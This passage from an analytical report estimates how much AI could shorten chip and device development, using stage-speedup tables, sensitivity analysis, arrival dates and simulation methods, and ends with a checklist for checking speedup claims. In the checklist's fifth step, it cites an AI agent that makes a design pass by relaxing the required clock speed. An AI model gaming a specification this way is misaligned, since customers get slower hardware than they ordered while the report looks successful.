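| Validation, with first fabrication | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Manufacturing ramp | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
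| Software adoption | 0.25 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 3 | 8 | 15 | | | |

The speedups are round, first-pass estimates based on the assumption that AI speeds up computer work a lot and physical work a little. The serial formula then gives the new length of each path.

| Path | Without AI | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: new chip, existing process | 36 months | 28.6 months (1.26x) | 20.0 months (1.80x) | 12.7 months (2.83x) |
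| B: device an existing fab can make | 8 years | 6.6 years (1.22x) | 4.5 years (1.78x) | 2.6 years (3.11x) |
| C: device needing a new process | 15 years | 11.9 years (1.26x) | 7.6 years (1.98x) | 4.1 years (3.67x) |

The speedups are similar even though C is five times as long as A, because roughly half the time in each path (58% in A, 44% in B and 53% in C) goes to stages that AI speeds up a lot. The time saved differs far more, with A finishing 16 months sooner in the central case and C more than seven years sooner.

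### Where the stage evidence supports other values

The next table compares the round inputs with the estimates based on the evidence for each stage. Each cell gives the low, central and high values.

| Stage | Round inputs | Estimates from the stage evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and device design | 1.5, 4, 20 | 1.3, 2.0, 4.1 |
| Process integration | 1.1, 1.5, 3 | 1.2, 1.5, 3.5 |
| Circuit design, ordinary digital chip | 1.5, 3, 10 | 1.2, 2.0, 4.6 |
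| Circuit design, new device | 1.5, 3, 10 | 1.1, 1.6, 3.0 |
| Validation without respins | 1.05, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.03, 1.16, 1.57 |
| Validation including respins | 1.05, 1.2, 1.5 | 1.04, 1.3, 2.0 |
| Ramp in an existing fab | 1, 1.1, 1.3 | 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 |
| Software, chip that runs today's models | 1.5, 3, 10 | 1.2, 1.6, 2.3 |
| Software, analog chip | 1.5, 3, 10 | 1.1, 1.5, 2.4 |

The largest disagreement is over discovery and device design. A speedup of 20 would leave B less than three weeks for device design, too little time to make even one batch of test wafers. Some evidence supports a speedup above the central estimate of 2. Adesiji and colleagues found that software tends to save more experiments when researchers have more variables to adjust, and a new device has many. But running fewer experiments does not shorten the schedule in proportion, and a speedup of 4 would also require laboratories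 to build devices faster.

Designing an ordinary digital chip ten times as fast would require writing and verification to take no time, and architecture and layout to go five times as fast. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes applying newer models to AMD's hardware and to designing a processor core from a specification, which is a reason to expect faster design in the future.

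The right value for validation depends on what the baseline includes. According to TechCentral, a foundry takes roughly six months to turn a tape-out into a finished chip unless the customer pays substantially more. In A, that leaves three months for bring-up and qualification and no time for a respin, so the round inputs are about right. B and C allow a full year, which includes the expected delay from respins. AI could prevent some respins, so the evidence supports 1.3 in the central case.

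The round speedup inputs are too low for the production ramp, unless packaging and memory stay so scarce that higher yield hardly matters. They are too high for software adoption. A threefold speedup is reasonable for writing the software, but operators still have to run trials and install machines.

| Path, with the estimates from the stage evidence | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.15x | 1.55x | 2.49x |
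| B | 1.14x | 1.52x | 2.70x |
| C | 1.17x | 1.60x | 2.90x |

These results use the unrounded stage estimates and assume that the device in B and C is analog. They are better estimates than the first set for projects starting now, because the first set's round inputs assume that AI has become much better at design and laboratory work than it is today.

### Testing the baseline for a new chip

Jalapeño provides a rough check on path A's baseline of 36 months without AI. Thirty-six months from OpenAI's first hires is mid-2027, but Shan and colleagues don't expect most of the output until the end of that year. Jalapeño will therefore take at least as long as the baseline even though it had help from AI, which suggests that 36 months is too short for a company's first large AI chip.

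If circuit design normally takes 27 months instead of 18, the baseline grows to 45 months. With the round central inputs, the path then takes 23 months, a speedup of 1.96. The longer baseline makes AI look more effective, but the chip arrives three months later than in the original estimate.

A respin would matter more. It would add nine months to the central case, which brings A from 20 months to 29 and cancels more than half of the time AI saved.

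### Sensitivity of the 15-year path

Changing one input at a time can show which inputs matter most. The table starts from C's central case, in which the whole path runs 1.98 times as fast. The third column shows the effect of doubling one stage's speedup while the others stay the same. The last column gives the difference in that stage's duration between the low and high inputs.

| Stage | Years left in the central case | End-to-end speedup if this stage's speedup doubles | Years between low and high inputs |
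|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 0.75 | 2.09x | 1.85 |
| Device design | 0.50 | 2.05x | 1.23 |
| Process integration | 2.67 | 2.41x | 2.30 |
| Circuit design | 0.50 | 2.05x | 0.85 |
| Validation | 0.83 | 2.10x | 0.29 |
| Manufacturing ramp | 1.82 | 2.25x | 0.46 |
| Software adoption | 0.50 | 2.05x | 0.85 |

Doubling the speedup of process integration from 1.5 to 3 raises the overall speedup to 2.41, while doubling that of discovery from 4 to 8 raises it only to 2.09. Even instant discovery would raise it only to 2.20. An AI developer who wants new hardware sooner should therefore put more effort into reducing the number of learning cycles than into proposing more materials.

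Doubling is more plausible for some stages than for others. A ramp that runs 2.2 times as fast would need packaging and memory suppliers to expand much sooner than they now expect to. The last column better shows how much the uncertainty in each input matters. Process integration still has the widest range of any single stage, but the speedups for discovery and device design depend on much of the same evidence, so if one is wrong, the other probably is too. Together those two stages account for 3.1 years. Better measurements of early laboratory work would therefore improve the forecast at least as much as better measurements of process integration.

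### Arrival dates

Suppose researchers first conceive of a device in late 2026 and it follows path C.

| Inputs | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round inputs | Late 2038 | Mid-2034 | Early 2031 |
| Estimates from the stage evidence | Late 2039 | Early 2036 | Early 2032 |

Without AI, this hardware would arrive in late 2041. The early-2031 date is hard to believe because it allows only 13 weeks for discovery and device design combined. Using the high estimate from the evidence for those two stages, about 1.2 years, moves the date to about the start of 2032.

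The arrival dates also depend on the assumed 15-year path without AI. Imec has already spent more than seven years getting two-dimensional materials to work on full-size wafers. If process integration without AI takes eight years instead of four, that path takes 19 years. With the round central inputs, the speedup falls only from 1.98 to 1.86, but the arrival date moves back nearly three years, from mid-2034 to early 2037.

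A new fab would cause a similar delay. If construction and ramp take 41 months with AI instead of four years without it, as in the central estimate, the device arrives in early 2036.

A device that already works in a laboratory skips discovery, which would take three years without AI. In the central case, AI shortens discovery to nine months, so skipping it moves the device's arrival from mid-2034 to late 2033. If AI speeds up discovery that much, today's laboratory devices will have a much smaller head start over devices nobody has thought of yet.

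All of these dates are calculated with the full speedups in effect from the first day, so the central and high dates are somewhat too early for a project starting now.

### Replacing three cases with a simulation

The low and high cases are useful for testing the arithmetic, but they are not the ends of a probability range, because their likelihood depends on whether the stages vary together. Suppose each stage has a 25% chance of its low speedup, a 50% chance of its central one and a 25% chance of its high one. If the seven stages vary independently, the chance that all of them come out low, giving the 11.9-year result, is 0.25^7, or about one in 16,000. If a single cause determines all seven, the chance is 25%.

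Path C takes 7.8 years on average, whether its stages are independent or always move together. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from the average, is 1.2 years in the first case and 2.8 years in the second. If the stages were independent, there would be about an 80% chance that the path takes between 6.2 and 9.4 years. An estimator who assumes independence without good reason will be far too confident.

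In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer works through the path thousands of times with different random inputs. *Project Makespan Estimation* (2017) notes that this gives a more complete picture than upper and lower bounds and can account for links between activities, but takes more computing time. The extra time is negligible for a path with seven stages.

The estimator first chooses a range for each stage's old duration as well as its speedup. Project planners often use optimistic, most likely and pessimistic values. Malone (2023), in *Managing Schedule Risk Expectations*, gives a common formula for combining them:

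Expected duration = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) ÷ 6

For process integration in path C, the three values are 1.3, 2.7 and 3.6 years, so the expected duration is 2.6 years. A simulation instead draws a different duration from the whole range on each run.

The estimator also has to decide which stages tend to be fast or slow together. *Robust Local Search for Solving RCPSP/max with Durational Uncertainty* (2014) gives bad weather and seasonal peaks as examples of events that delay many tasks at once. Its scheduling rules fail when such delays are correlated. For new hardware, a stronger AI model could speed up every stage that involves computer work. But the same AI boom could slow the ramp, so some stages may be slow when others are fast.

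A copula can link stages whose ranges have different shapes. *Real Options for Project Schedules (ROPS)* (2007) uses one to compare the risks of related projects, converting each project's results to a bell curve before calculating how they vary together. A simple version for path C gives each stage a score on every run:

zᵢ = √ρ × g + √(1 − ρ) × eᵢ

All the stages share g, a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each stage i also has its own random number, eᵢ, drawn from the same distribution, and ρ sets how strongly the stages are linked, from 0 to 1. The computer converts each stage's score into a percentile and takes the speedup at that percentile of the stage's range. With ρ at 0.5, the standard deviation for path C is about two years. To represent a boom that slows the ramp, the estimator can reverse the sign of g for the ramp stage.

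Each run should also follow the order of the tasks instead of adding up the stages. In the earlier estimate for a ramp in an existing fab, yield learning, equipment delivery, and packaging and memory supply run in parallel. If each has a 25% chance of its low case, a 50% chance of its central case and a 25% chance of its high case, their average durations are 15.75, 16.5 and 17 months. The ramp takes 18.8 months on average because it ends only when the slowest of the three is finished. The simulation should also include respins as events that happen in only some runs.

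Malone describes schedule-risk methods as tools for "success driven" schedules, so the estimator has to add the possibility of failure separately. Suppose a device has a 50% chance of getting through discovery and device design, then a 50% chance of getting through process integration, and then an 80% chance of getting through the remaining stages. Only 20% of simulated runs reach a data center. If half of those do so by mid-2034, the forecast should give a 10% chance of arrival by then. A forecast of just "2034" would omit the 80% chance that the device never arrives.

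*Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) lists results worth reporting for construction projects: the average finishing time, its variance, the chance of missing a target date, and the share of runs in which each activity is on the critical path. The average can mislead here because it leaves out runs that don't finish. A table of the chance of arrival by 2030, 2035 and 2040 avoids this. The critical-path share helps show which tasks are worth speeding up. In the ramp example, yield learning sets the finishing date in 28% of cases if the three tasks vary independently, so speeding it up would often make no difference.

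More simulation runs cannot make up for unreliable inputs, such as a guessed range for process integration. An estimator should publish the ranges and the assumed links along with the result.

### Checking someone else's claim

A reader can check a claimed speedup in six steps.

1. Write down the events that start and end both the old and the new time. A mismatch often shows up as different wording in the headline and the text, as with Jalapeño's "production" and "tape-out". The measured activity can also differ from the one that matters. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that better autonomous navigation increased the Perseverance Mars rover's average daily driving distance about tenfold, but notes that this supports no conclusion about a rock sample.

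2. Find out where the old time comes from. Warning signs include a range without a source, a company's original plan, and a comparison with random search. The performance target matters too. Adesiji and colleagues list two figures from one search for tough structures. The software needed 18 times fewer experiments than an evenly spaced search to match that search's best result, but 56 times fewer when the target was the software's own best result.

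3. Ask what the next task was waiting for. If a report gives a program's running time but no earlier date for the next milestone, the faster task may not have been on the critical path.

4. Check the units. "Per month", "per engineer" and "productivity" usually indicate throughput or effort. Peer review shows how far effort and elapsed time can diverge. One study cited in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) found that the process took 17 weeks, although reviewers spent only about six hours on each review in each round. Instant reviews would save roughly one working day per round.

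5. Compare the acceptance standards. Warning signs are a shorter list of tests, a changed specification, or more faults later on. Wang gives the example of an AI agent that "solves" a timing problem by relaxing the required clock speed. The design then passes, but the chip is slower than the customer ordered.

6. Count the projects that started, including those that failed or are still running. An average based only on finished projects is the usual sign that someone has left these out. Suppose four of ten projects finish after two years and the other six are unfinished after five. The finished ones took two years on average. Wang suggests counting each unfinished project at the full observation time and reporting the success rate beside the result. The average is then 3.8 years, with a success rate of 40%, and the true average is higher still.

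Another claim Wang cites, from the chip-design software company Cadence, is a good test of these steps. In June 2026 Cadence announced that a particular cycle of checking a chip's logic had fallen from five weeks to less than a day, a speedup of at least 35. The cycle ends with checked RTL code, well before tape-out. If path A's critical path includes one such cycle, the saving is about five weeks out of 36 months, and the whole path becomes 1.03 times as fast. If the team has to repeat the cycle six times in a row, the saving is almost seven months and the speedup is 1.23. Using Cadence's figure in an estimate therefore requires knowing how many of these cycles the project has to wait for.
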